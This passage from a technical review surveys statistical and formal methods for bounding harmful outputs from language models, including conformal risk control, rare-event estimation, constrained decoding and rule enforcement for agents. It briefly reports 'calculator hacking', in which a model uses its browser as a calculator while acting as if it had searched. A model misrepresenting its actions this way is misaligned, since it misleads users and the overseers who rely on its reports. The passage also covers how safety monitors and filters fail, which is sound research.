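| Questions | Certified | Declared unable to meet the limit | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 0% | 9.3 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 14.7 |
| Hard | 0% | 100% | 6.1 |

The verdicts are sensible, but the reported draw counts do not match the published formula. With ε = 40%, the program needs at least 17 draws to certify a prompt, even if every answer is valid, and at least 7 to reject one. The averages of 9.3 and 6.1 are below these minimums, so the experiment must have used a different margin, and it is unclear whether the 95% confidence applies.

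A 40% limit is also very loose. For a 1% limit, the published margin would require about 32,000 valid answers in a row for every prompt. A test designed for runs without failures would require about 300, which is still a lot of computing for one reply.

It is also odd that the program returns a fresh, unchecked answer after checking at least 17 others. Returning one that had already passed would satisfy the verifier every time, with no extra computation. The procedure makes more sense if many users will send the same prompt and the verifier is too slow to check every reply. Even then, δ only limits how often the test certifies a bad prompt, not how often users get an invalid answer from a bad prompt that has been certified.

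### How often a system has to refuse

Refusing is sometimes the only way to meet a limit. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out how much refusal is unavoidable when the limit α applies to the average loss among released answers. Let μ be the model's average loss if it answers everything, M the highest possible loss and p the share of prompts it answers. Released answers contribute at most αp to μ, and refused ones at most M(1 − p), so μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p). Rearranging gives

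share refused ≥ (μ − α)/(M − α).

For example, a model with 72 billion parameters made errors on 24% of a task of finding names in news articles. To reduce this to 10% with M = 1, it has to refuse at least 15.6% of the time, however much calibration data the developer has. On a set of questions people had typed into Google, the average error rate was 80% and the minimum refusal rate was 78%.

Reaching this minimum requires a confidence score that picks out the worst answers perfectly. If the score is unrelated to correctness, every threshold leaves the same error rate among the released answers, so the system can meet the limit only by refusing everything. Real scores are somewhere in between. The best general-purpose score in Kotte's tests was the share of ten resampled answers that agreed with the main one. It ranked a good answer above a bad one 60% to 82% of the time, depending on the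 dataset.

Kotte compared three confidence bounds on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with δ = 10% and targets from 5% to 20%. Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of them, and Bernstein's bound, which accounts for the variance, certified 72. A betting method certified 80. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1, bets repeatedly that the average loss is below the target, and certifies a threshold if the stake reaches 1/δ. Most of the other combinations had error rates far above their targets. Over five random splits of data from the same source, only one of the betting method's 409 certified combinations exceeded its target.

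Kotte tests thresholds from strictest to most permissive and stops at the first failure, instead of using a Bonferroni correction. An unsafe threshold can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes. The probability of that is at most δ, so each test can use the full δ.

The formulas also give the smallest number of released calibration answers that can certify a target at δ = 10%, assuming none of them contains an error:

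| Target | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 71 | 49 |
| 1% | 14,979 | 701 | 463 |
| 0.1% | about 1.5 million | 6,992 | 4,608 |
| 0% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

These guarantees all assume that the calibration data resemble the prompts in use. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, such as news articles and then social media posts, the error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 trials. A method that adjusts the threshold as results come in did no better. Before any refusals, the error rate on the new data was at least 40%, so any method that met the target would have had to refuse at least a third of the prompts. A monitor that received a label for every answer, including those it withheld, met the target in all 16 trials.

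Kotte argues that such complete feedback is necessary if conditions can change arbitrarily. An adversary can wait until the system releases its first answer and make that answer wrong, so the error rate among released answers is 100%. But this argument also applies to the monitor, which has to release an answer before seeing the label. The monitor's theorem avoids the problem by limiting a different average, taken over all answers that scored above a threshold, whether or not the user saw them.

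### What a failure probability of zero would take

A developer can make δ very small with only a modest increase in the risk limit. If 1,000 calibration responses all have zero risk, the first C-SafeGen formula gives the same limit as a test with no failures, r̂ = 1 − δ^(1/1000). This is 0.3% at δ = 5% and 2.1% at one in a billion. Even at δ = 10^−100 the limit is 21%. But at δ = 0 it jumps to 100%, which is uninformative because no risk can be higher.

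The other methods also fail at δ = 0. In chance-constrained inference, the margin becomes infinite, so every prompt ends without a verdict and the program never answers. In the betting method, the stake would have to become infinite. The basic conformal rule has no δ, but it fails similarly at a limit of α = 0. Since 1/(n + 1) is above zero for every n, the filter has to refuse everything.

A method that relies on test results alone will sometimes approve a dangerous system, whatever formula it uses, because any system that doesn't fail every time can pass a finite test by luck. Refusing every prompt is the only policy such a method can approve with no chance of error.

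A filter that scores each response before release can give a guarantee that holds with probability one, because it does not have to predict anything from a sample. However, the guarantee covers only what the program can compute at that point. Calibration can limit harm as judged by human annotators, but only on average or with confidence below 100%.

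## Bounding the chance of a harmful output, once and over many uses

Most calibrated limits apply to an average over many prompts. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead try to bound the chance that one particular prompt leads to a harmful response.

The method takes a fixed model, prompt and maximum response length. An oracle labels any text harmful or harmless. It can be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, because the method uses only its labels. The unknown is p, the probability that a random response to this prompt is harmful. Calculating p exactly would require checking every possible response. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and 128 tokens per response, there are about 10^640 of them.

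### A lower bound from part of the tree

The possible responses form a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the way. Suppose a model has a 0.01 probability of opening with "First" and then a 0.02 probability of following it with a forbidden word. Every response that begins this way contains the forbidden word, so the program can add 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to a running total without exploring the branch further. If it finds another harmful branch with probability 0.0001, the total rises to 0.0003.

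This total never exceeds p because the branches don't overlap, the model supplies their exact probabilities, and unexplored branches could only add to the sum. The bound is therefore "sound", meaning that it holds with certainty and not just at 95% or 99% confidence, although a poor search makes it lower.

To guide the search, Nazeri and colleagues take 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses that an unrestricted model gave to the prompt. The difference between the two groups' average internal activations gives a "harmful direction". The program then expands partial responses that are fairly probable and whose activations point in that direction.

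The argument assumes that once the oracle judges a text harmful, it also judges every continuation of that text harmful. A word list meets this condition, but a classifier may not. It might flag "Here is how to build a bomb" and then approve "Here is how to build a bomb shelter". The running total could then exceed p, unless the first harmful verdict counts as final.

The bound also points the wrong way for a safety guarantee. A lower bound of one in a million proves that the model is at least that dangerous, but p could still be 50%. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound, and Nazeri and colleagues get theirs from ordinary sampling, with a method called the Clopper–Pearson interval. If none of n independent responses is harmful, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or roughly 3.7/n. (The 3/m rule gives a slightly lower limit because it allows the whole 5% error on one side.)

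The experiments used three open models, Phi-4, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, with responses of up to 128 tokens. Each method could generate only 1,000 tokens in total. These results are for one sampling setting, in which the model chooses among the 20 likeliest tokens at each step:

| Model and request | Harmful share in sample | 95% interval from sampling | Sound lower bound from tree |
|---|---|---|---|
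| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 0 | 0 to 28.4% | 3 × 10^−14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ingredients of an explosive | 0 | 0 to 5.2% | 4 × 10^−7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ways to rob a bank | 2.5% | 0.06% to 13.1% | 8 × 10^−9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tools for hacking Wi-Fi | 10% | 2.7% to 23.5% | 6 × 10^−16 |

The upper limits are high because 1,000 tokens make very few responses; a limit of 28.4% corresponds to only 11. For Phi-4, the true probability could be anywhere from 3 in 100 trillion to more than a quarter.

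Tree search does better than sampling in the first two rows, where sampling found nothing. In the last two, harmful outputs were common enough to show up in a handful of samples, and the lower limits from sampling are higher than those from tree search by factors of tens of thousands and tens of trillions. The sampled limits have up to a 2.5% chance of being wrong. All four oracles were word lists, and the one for bank robbery included "gun" and "fire", so a response that only warned about guns would have counted as harmful.

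In principle, a program could also use the tree to get a sound upper bound, by adding up the probabilities of complete harmless responses and subtracting the total from 1. But to prove that p is below one in a million, it would have to find harmless responses that together make up more than 99.9999% of the probability. That may be possible for one-word answers but is unlikely to be for a page of text.

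### Estimates of rare harm

Most researchers estimate the chance of a harmful output because sound bounds are harder to get. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that checking a single response per request can miss much of the risk. They sent 313 harmful requests to small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it generated 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

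To avoid generating so many responses, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's activations so that it often gives harmful responses, and sample from this altered model. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, a harmful response with probability 0.00001 under the original model and 0.1 under the altered one gets a weight of 0.0001. Harmless responses get a weight of zero, and the average weight over all samples estimates p. These estimates agreed with those from plain sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

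Importance sampling is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far too low. Suppose a model can go wrong in two ways, each with probability one in a million, and the altered model used for sampling makes only one of them common. Nearly every run will then estimate the total probability as one in a million instead of two in a million, and the results won't show the error. A sound lower bound can also be too low, but it isn't meant as an estimate of the true value.

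Other methods estimate the probability of even rarer events. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain the model to make a chosen event common, then reweight the samples in the same way. They tested this with GPT-2 and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters, on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. Their program copies partial responses that seem to be heading towards harm, drops some of the others, and adjusts how much each remaining response counts so that the estimate stays correct on average.

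Sound bounds and these estimates are both limited when they apply to one prompt, because a small change in wording can change p enormously. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia roughly once in a million tries, and to a paraphrase of it 19% of the time.

### From one response to a billion

Even a tiny p matters if a system answers enough requests. If m independent responses are each harmful with probability p, then all of them are harmless with probability (1−p)^m. The chance of at least one harmful response is therefore

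1 − (1−p)^m,

and the expected number of harmful responses is mp. For p = one in a million:

| Uses | Chance of at least one harmful response | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 10 |
| 1 billion | All but certain | 1,000 |

If each query independently has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the expected number of harmful outputs in a million queries is 1, but the chance of at least one is about 63%. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat this chance as approximately 1.

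Liu and colleagues report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. If one response in a million were harmful, ChatGPT would produce more than 2,500 harmful responses a day. For the chance of even one failure in a billion responses to stay below 1%, the chance of failure per response, p, would have to be below about 10^−11. A developer relying on testing alone would need roughly 300 billion responses without a failure to support that limit.

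The same arithmetic makes small lower bounds informative. The sound lower bound for Llama-3.2-3B was 4 in 10 million, so if 2.5 million people sent that prompt, the chance of at least one harmful response would be at least 63%.

Developers can also train a model to produce harmful responses less often. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a learned sampler that searches for bad outputs during training, so the model can learn to avoid them. If such training cut p by a factor of 100, the system could answer 100 times as many requests at the same total risk, though it would still fail if it ran for long enough.

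### When failures depend on one another

The 63% figure assumes that the uses are independent. If a system instead stores a single response and sends it to a million people, the chance of any harm is one in a million, but a harmful response reaches all of them. At the other extreme, if exactly one use in every million fails, the chance of at least one failure is 100%. In all three cases, p is one in a million for each use and the expected number of failures is 1.

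By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure over many uses is at most the sum of the chances for each use, however the uses depend on one another. If each of a thousand uses has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is at most 0.1%.

Uncertainty about the model creates dependence too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model never fails and a 50% chance that it fails twice in every million uses. The average failure rate is again one in a million. The chance of at least one failure is 43% over a million uses, and by a billion uses it has leveled off at 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the model never fails. Attackers create a more dangerous kind of dependence, because they can learn from each refusal and improve the next attempt. The failure rate on the first attempt may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on the hundredth.

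### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Users send many different prompts, and a few of these may account for most of the risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to forecast how dangerous the worst prompts in a much larger deployment will be. For each test prompt, the paper measures the probability that the model responds with a given harmful behaviour.

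The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the probability of harm that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The theory suggests that, for large n, −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 100,000. Then −ln Q(n) falls from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 0.83. Two more tenfold increases in n bring it to 8.0, so the forecast probability of harm for the worst prompt in 100,000 is about 0.03%.

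Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten riskiest test prompts. They tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous error. The test and deployment prompts always came from the same source, so these results do not cover attackers who adapt.

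OpenAI has tried a more direct approach with real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next response in conversations from an earlier model. They used an automated grader to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared these predicted rates with the rates after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

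Predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, although it did better on most of the rates that changed substantially.

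Direct simulation is likely to miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in one million simulated conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%.

Rare-event methods can estimate smaller probabilities, but only for prompts whose distribution the researchers can specify. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate random prompts from another model's vocabulary and estimate how often these prompts trigger extremely long or repetitive responses. They warn that the results do not estimate how often real users would see such behaviour.

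### Endless use and the Borel–Cantelli lemma

Suppose a system runs forever and its t-th use fails with probability p_t. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, as stated in *Resolving Nondeterminism with Randomness* (2025), if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite, then with probability one only finitely many uses fail.

If use t fails with probability p_t, then by the union bound the chance of any failure after use T is at most p_(T+1) + p_(T+2) + …. If the sum of all the p_t is finite, this remainder shrinks to zero as T grows. Infinitely many failures would require a failure after every T, so their probability is no larger than any of these remainders and must be zero, even if the failures are not independent.

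The table compares three patterns that all start with a failure probability of 1%. The percentages assume that uses are independent.

| Failure probability at use t | Sum | At least one failure in 1,000 uses | In a billion uses | In endless use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Infinite | 99.996% | All but certain | 100% |
| 0.01/t | Infinite | 7% | 19% | 100% |
| 0.01/t² | 0.0164 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

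If the chance of failure on use t is 0.01/t², the system has a 98.4% chance of never failing. If the chance is 0.01/t, failures never stop entirely, but a billion uses produce only 0.2 of them on average. A system that fails on each of its first thousand uses and never again also satisfies the lemma, because its failure probabilities have a finite sum. A system with an infinite sum can therefore be better for users than one with a finite sum and many early failures.

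The second Borel–Cantelli lemma applies to the first two rows. If the sum of the p_t is infinite and the failures are independent, then infinitely many uses fail with probability one. The independence condition is essential. Suppose a single random draw at the start decides whether every use fails, which has probability 1%, or none does. Each p_t is then 1%, so the sum is infinite, but the system has a 99% chance of never failing.

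*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) includes a version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma that is more useful when attackers learn. It replaces p_t, the probability of failure on use t, with the probability of that failure given everything that happened before it. If these conditional probabilities have a finite sum with probability one, then only finitely many failures occur, with probability one.

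A fixed model that answers the same mix of prompts has a constant failure probability p, so the sum of its failure probabilities over unlimited uses is infinite unless p is zero. A failure probability that shrinks each time is more practical for a series of tests, because the developer can choose how strict each test is. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies this to systems that modify themselves. Test k may accept a change that brings no improvement with probability at most δ/(k(k+1)). Over infinitely many tests these limits add up to δ, so the chance of ever accepting such a change is at most δ. Later tests need more evidence. With δ = 5%, a standard test needs about 4.6 times as much data to accept the thousandth proposed change as to accept the first, if both show the same measured improvement.

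Strict limits on risk also block safe changes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a classifier that approves or rejects a million proposed changes. If its scores for safe and unsafe changes form bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the limits on the chance of wrongly accepting an unsafe change add up to 1, it can accept at most about 87 safe changes on average. A program that accepts a change only after proving it safe has no such ceiling. If the risks have a finite sum, failures almost surely stop eventually, and there is a positive chance that none ever happens, provided no single failure is certain. Neither result is the same as safety with probability one, so Scrivens is wrong to call such a system "almost surely safe".

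### Staying safe for ever

A robot or power plant begins each step in the state where the last one ended. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove that such a system has a positive chance of staying within a safe region forever from some starting point if and only if the region contains an invariant set. An invariant set is a set of states that the system, once inside, never leaves with probability one.

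For example, let the state be a number x that becomes x/2 + d at each step, where d is a random disturbance between −1 and 1. If x is between −2 and 2, then x/2 is between −1 and 1, so the next state is also between −2 and 2. This range is an invariant set. If the safe region runs only from −1.9 to 1.9, a long enough run of disturbances close to 1 will push x past 1.9 from any starting point. Such a run has a small but positive probability, so if the system runs indefinitely, it eventually leaves the region with probability one.

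The general argument is similar. If there is no invariant set, then for some N and some η > 0, the system has at least probability η of leaving the region within N steps, wherever in the region it starts. Its chance of staying in the region for kN steps is therefore at most (1−η)^k, which tends to zero as k grows.

The theorem requires that the rule giving the next state be known and continuous, and that the safe region and the range of disturbances both be bounded and include their edges. The disturbances must be independent, with the same distribution at every step, and every part of their range must have positive probability. Under these conditions, the invariant set can be made robust, so that no possible disturbance, however unlikely, leads out of it. Engineers can look for such a set without knowing how likely each disturbance is.

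A system that starts inside the invariant set stays safe forever with probability one. If it starts outside, Wu and colleagues use sampled disturbances to bound its chance of reaching the set safely. Suppose it needs at most 20 steps to get there, and the function that certifies its progress has ten adjustable parameters. About 48,000 samples are then enough to show, with 99.9999% confidence, that it stays safe forever with probability at least 0.999^20, or 98%.

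The theorem does not apply directly to language models, because tokens are discrete, but a similar argument works because a model with limited context has finitely many possible inputs. If an ordinary softmax model has some chance, however small, of responding harmfully to every prompt, then the smallest such probability is above zero, and over endless use the model will cause harm with probability one.

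## Rules a program can check exactly: constrained decoding

Constrained decoding gives chosen strings a probability of exactly zero, which an ordinary softmax model can't do. It works when the cost depends on a yes-or-no rule that a program can check without error, such as "the output is a valid file" or "the output contains none of these words". A response has cost 0 if it obeys the rule and 1 if it breaks it, and the budget is 0.

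### Masking tokens

Before the model picks each token, the program finds which tokens the rule allows and adds −∞ to the scores of all the others, a step called masking. Softmax then gives the masked tokens a probability of zero, since exp(−∞) = 0. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the probability of an allowed token v as exp(z_v) divided by the sum of exp(z_w) over all allowed tokens w, where z_v is the score of v.

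The program has to remove any token that would break the rule immediately or make it impossible to satisfy later. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, call a partial output viable if at least one continuation satisfies the rule. A mask is sound if every token it allows keeps the output viable, and complete if it allows every such token. With a sound but incomplete mask, the output never breaks the rule, but the mask may block good answers.

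For example, suppose a language model writes orders for a machine that dispenses medicine, and each order must be one or two digits followed by "mg". A finite automaton can enforce this rule. It has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads each token:

| State | Read so far | Digit | "mg" | End of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Go to B | Masked | Masked |
| B | One digit | Go to C | Go to D | Masked |
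| C | Two digits | Masked | Go to D | Masked |
| D | A complete order | Masked | Masked | Stop |

The program masks all other tokens, including "g", in every state. Suppose the model has written "5" and gives "g" a probability of 0.6, "mg" 0.3 and the ten digits 0.1 in total. After masking, "mg" has a probability of 0.75 and the digits share 0.25. The machine can never receive an order for "5 g", even though "g" was the model's most probable next token.

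Now suppose an order can have at most two tokens before the end of the text. After "5", a second digit would lead to state C, where the order needs one more token but none is left. The program therefore masks the digits as well, and "mg" gets a probability of 1. To find which tokens to mask, the program works backwards from D and records which states can still reach D with the tokens that remain. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) uses this kind of backward pass to guarantee a valid output within a set length.

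Every finished order obeys the rule because the output starts viable, every allowed token keeps it viable, and the program allows the text to end only in state D. This is a sure guarantee, and it holds however bad the model's probabilities are. The program also never gets stuck, because a viable output has at least one allowed next step and softmax gives that step a positive probability.

Without a length limit, the guarantee covers only outputs that end. If the rule allowed any number of digits, the model could keep writing digits forever. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) describes a program that avoids this by always keeping one complete, valid ending that fits the remaining length. The program replaces that ending only after it has verified another.

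Real file formats are harder to handle because tokens don't line up with the units of the grammar. One token may contain two closing brackets, and another only the first three letters of "true". Bhat and colleagues used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to show that an algorithm called GreatGramma computes exactly the right mask. They found a bug in the published version, which could accept "ab" as a finished output when the rule was "any number of copies of *ab*, then *a*". They fixed the bug, but their proof needs some conditions, including a whitespace character that always separates words and otherwise has no effect. Python and YAML, where spaces carry meaning, may not meet this condition.

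### A certain rule and uncertain estimates

Masking can produce strange text. Suppose a model opens 90% of its answers with A and 10% with B. Only 1% of the answers that open with A obey the rule, but all of those that open with B do. About 8% of the answers that obey the rule therefore open with A. The masked model still opens with A 90% of the time, because the mask allows any opening that can lead to a valid answer, and those answers must then end in one of the rare valid ways.

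*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) addresses this with NFA-LM, a system that multiplies each token's probability by the estimated chance that the rest of the text will satisfy the rule. The estimate comes from a hidden Markov model (HMM), a simpler statistical model trained to imitate the language model.

The rule takes the form of a nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA), in which the same token can lead to several states at once. An NFA can be much smaller than an ordinary automaton. For the rule "the twentieth token from the end is a keyword", it needs about 20 states instead of about a million. However, calculating the exact chance of satisfying the rule can take far too long, so NFA-LM estimates it from random samples of valid endings prepared in advance.

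Sun and Meel prove two kinds of guarantee. The first is that every sequence the system returns satisfies the rule, however inaccurate the estimates are. For the last token, the program runs the automaton on each possible finished sequence instead of using an estimate. It gives the token that completes the sequence a weight of 1 if the automaton accepts the sequence and 0 if it doesn't, so it never selects a token that would make the sequence invalid. The proof doesn't involve probability because the program checks the actual sequence, as a refusal filter does. It does require at least one token to have a positive weight at every step, since otherwise the program can't select a token.

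The second guarantee limits the error in the estimates. For any given sequence that is possible under the HMM, with probability at least 1−δ over the random samples, the estimates at every step are within a fraction ε of the HMM's true values. Also with probability at least 1−δ, the system's output distribution is within total variation distance nε of the one that exact HMM values would produce, where n is the number of tokens. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

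The experiments used ε = δ = 0.1 and outputs of up to 64 tokens. At that length the bound is 6.4, which guarantees nothing because total variation can't exceed 1. A bound of 0.1 would need an ε 64 times smaller and, by the paper's formula for running time, about 4,000 times as much computation. The estimates were much more accurate than the theorem requires, with a largest error of about 0.3% on the 232 tasks where exact values were available. But even perfect estimates would match only the HMM, which may be a poor approximation of the language model.

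Sun and Meel tested 500 tasks, each of which asked for text that used certain concepts and obeyed a rule, such as having some keyword on both sides of a separator. These are the results for Gemma-4-E2B, a small open model:

| Method | Obeyed the rule | Seconds per task | Quality, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 45.4% | 1.0 | 2.70 |
| XGrammar (masking only) | 100% | 2.5 | 1.84 |
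| Ctrl-G (exact HMM values) | 43.4% | 155.6 | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 | 2.48 |

Across the three models tested, prompting alone succeeded on 38.0% to 61.2% of tasks. Ctrl-G failed mainly on rules with large automata, where it ran out of time or memory. Another language model graded quality only for outputs that obeyed the rule, so the quality scores in different rows cover different sets of tasks. Still, one XGrammar output clearly shows the weakness of plain masking. After a good sentence about an actress curling her hair, it repeats the word "end" dozens of times before adding the remaining required keyword.

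The proof already puts NFA-LM's failure rate at zero, so its perfect score mainly checks that the software does what the proof assumes.

### Rules on an agent's actions

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a search engine or an email account. Rules for agents often concern the order of actions, for example "never issue a refund before checking the customer's identity". Linear temporal logic can express these rules precisely, using operators such as "always", "next" and "until".

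*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that returns a tool call only if the record of calls would still obey the rules with that call added. If the system can't find such a call after a set number of attempts, it returns an error call that does nothing. A record that starts within the rules therefore stays within them. *Soteria* (2026) combines rules about the whole record with a precondition for each tool, so a payment tool might accept only amounts below $100.

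*Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (Cheang, Hulette and colleagues, August 2026) describes Autogrammar, an agent built at Amazon Web Services to learn the grammars of specialised query languages. Other systems can then use these grammars to check their output. The agent is controlled by rules written in temporal logic. The language model chooses each action, and if its choice would break a rule, the program prompts it to choose again. One rule forbids testing the same grammar twice unless the training examples have changed in between. Another forces the agent to return a grammar once its time is up.

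With these efficiency rules, Autogrammar ran 3.8 times faster. Most of the speedup probably comes from the 120-minute time limit, since without the rules the agent took 461 minutes on average for Amazon's own query language. Precision showed no statistically significant change for any of the three languages tested. The figures make sense only if precision means the share of rejected queries that were invalid. But the faster agent learned a much more permissive grammar for Amazon's language, which rejected 18% of invalid queries, down from 56%.

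Cheang and colleagues also tested a grammar that Autogrammar learned from all the available data. Six language models wrote queries for ten real tasks, with up to five attempts to produce one that the grammar accepted. The grammar significantly raised the share of queries that ran without an error on eight of the ten tasks. The test didn't measure whether the queries answered the question.

The agent is also guaranteed never to train on test data, because none of its tools can open that data. The guarantee doesn't depend on temporal logic or on how the language model behaves.

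### Keeping a learned score away from its limit

The methods above enforce rules about text or actions. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to control a learned toxicity score while the language model is still computing. It treats the model's layers as a continuous flow in which each token's internal representation moves over time. A classifier scores the last token's representation for toxicity. The clearance h is the toxicity threshold minus this score, so a negative h counts as toxic. An earlier method keeps h from going below zero but lets it get arbitrarily close. Singh and colleagues want h to stay above a margin ε.

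They use a barrier Lyapunov function, such as

V(h) = ln(h/(h − ε)).

With ε = 0.1, V is about 0.4 at h = 0.3 and 2.4 at h = 0.11, and it grows without limit as h approaches 0.1. To control h, the program adjusts the first token's representation, which influences the last token through the model's attention. At each moment it makes the smallest correction that ensures V falls exponentially towards its value at a target clearance whenever V is above that value.

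V can therefore never exceed the larger of its starting value and its value at the target. Both values are finite, and h could reach the margin only if V became infinite, so h never reaches it. The infinite penalty in *Sauté RL* is similar, but it applies only after a violation, while V rises as h approaches the margin.

The method works only if a push on the first token can move the last token's representation in any direction. For each fixed time and state, this is true for "almost every" setting of the attention parameters, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero, like the diagonal of the square in the dart example. But the exceptions can differ between states. Suppose a model with parameter p failed only in the state s = p. Almost every p would work in any given state, yet every p would fail in some state. Developers therefore have to check their own trained model across the whole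 region where it will operate. "Almost every" also describes only the parameter settings, not the probability that a response will be safe.

Singh and colleagues exclude prompts that start at or below the margin, and prompts from which h initially falls too fast or, near the margin, doesn't rise fast enough. The guarantee also doesn't cover states where the classifier's slope is zero, including some of the least toxic ones, because a small push there has no immediate effect on the score. It assumes a smooth classifier, pushes of unlimited strength and continuous computation, whereas real language models compute in discrete layers and sample their tokens. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed models.

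The simulation had two tokens moving on a circle. In 150 trials without disturbances, h never went below zero, but it fell below the margin in two trials (1.3%), probably because the program updated its push at intervals, while the theorem assumes continuous updates. When an adversary disturbed the push by up to 0.10, h fell below the margin in 42% of trials and below zero in 18%. With the earlier method, h fell below zero in 55%. The new method also pushed about 56 times as hard as the earlier one. A refusal fallback would be a far simpler way to limit the score of a finished response.

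### Obeying the rule and avoiding harm

Masking can enforce a list of banned words without exception, but the model can still express the same idea in other words. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) reported a test of such lists on chatbots. Toxicity, as measured by a safety classifier, fell only slightly because the chatbots still wrote unsafe replies made up entirely of permitted words.

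In the party game Taboo, players describe a word without using the most obvious related words, and others guess it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had language models play in Italian with 194 cards. When a program masked the forbidden words, Gemma-3-4b followed the rules on 98.5% of cards, compared with 91.2% when it had only instructions. Nearly all the remaining failures came from using the target word, which wasn't on the list of forbidden words.

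There is no sign that blocking words hid the idea. People guessed the word from 38.10% of the descriptions written with constrained generation, compared with 23.44% of those written with instructions alone. The percentages fit 24 correct guesses out of 63 and 15 out of 64, so the gap could be due to chance. Getting the idea across without the blocked words is the aim in Taboo, but it would be a serious failure if the idea were how to make a poison.

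Word lists can also block too much. One card banned "per la miseria", an Italian exclamation. The program treated "per" and "la" as forbidden stems and masked 2,171 tokens, including "larghezza", which means "width". A longer list would catch more paraphrases but also block more harmless text.

An exact rule comes much closer to what people want when the goal is a matter of form. For example, a file that another program has to read needs valid syntax, which constrained decoding can guarantee. The contents may still be wrong, as when a correctly formatted travel booking has the wrong date.

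Limits on tool calls can also work well, because an agent can't send an email if the program blocks every tool that can send one. But the developer has to know every way the agent could send email. An agent that can run arbitrary commands on a computer may be able to do it without the email tool. Similarly, the medicine dispenser's rule caps each order at 99 mg, but the model could still place the same order twenty times unless another rule limits the daily total.

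## When the cost model misses harm

A program can check a cap of 99 mg without error, but most kinds of harm have no such rule, so a cost model has to estimate them. The model can mistakenly score a harmful response as safe (a miss) or a harmless one as harmful (a false alarm).

### The two places harm can come from

Let S be the event that the system returns a response scored as safe, meaning C(x,y) ≤ d. Harm can occur with or without S, so

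P(harm) = P(harm given S)·P(S) + P(harm given not S)·P(not S).

In the worst case every response over the budget is harmful. Replacing P(harm given not S) with 1 gives

P(harm) ≤ P(harm given S)·P(S) + P(not S).

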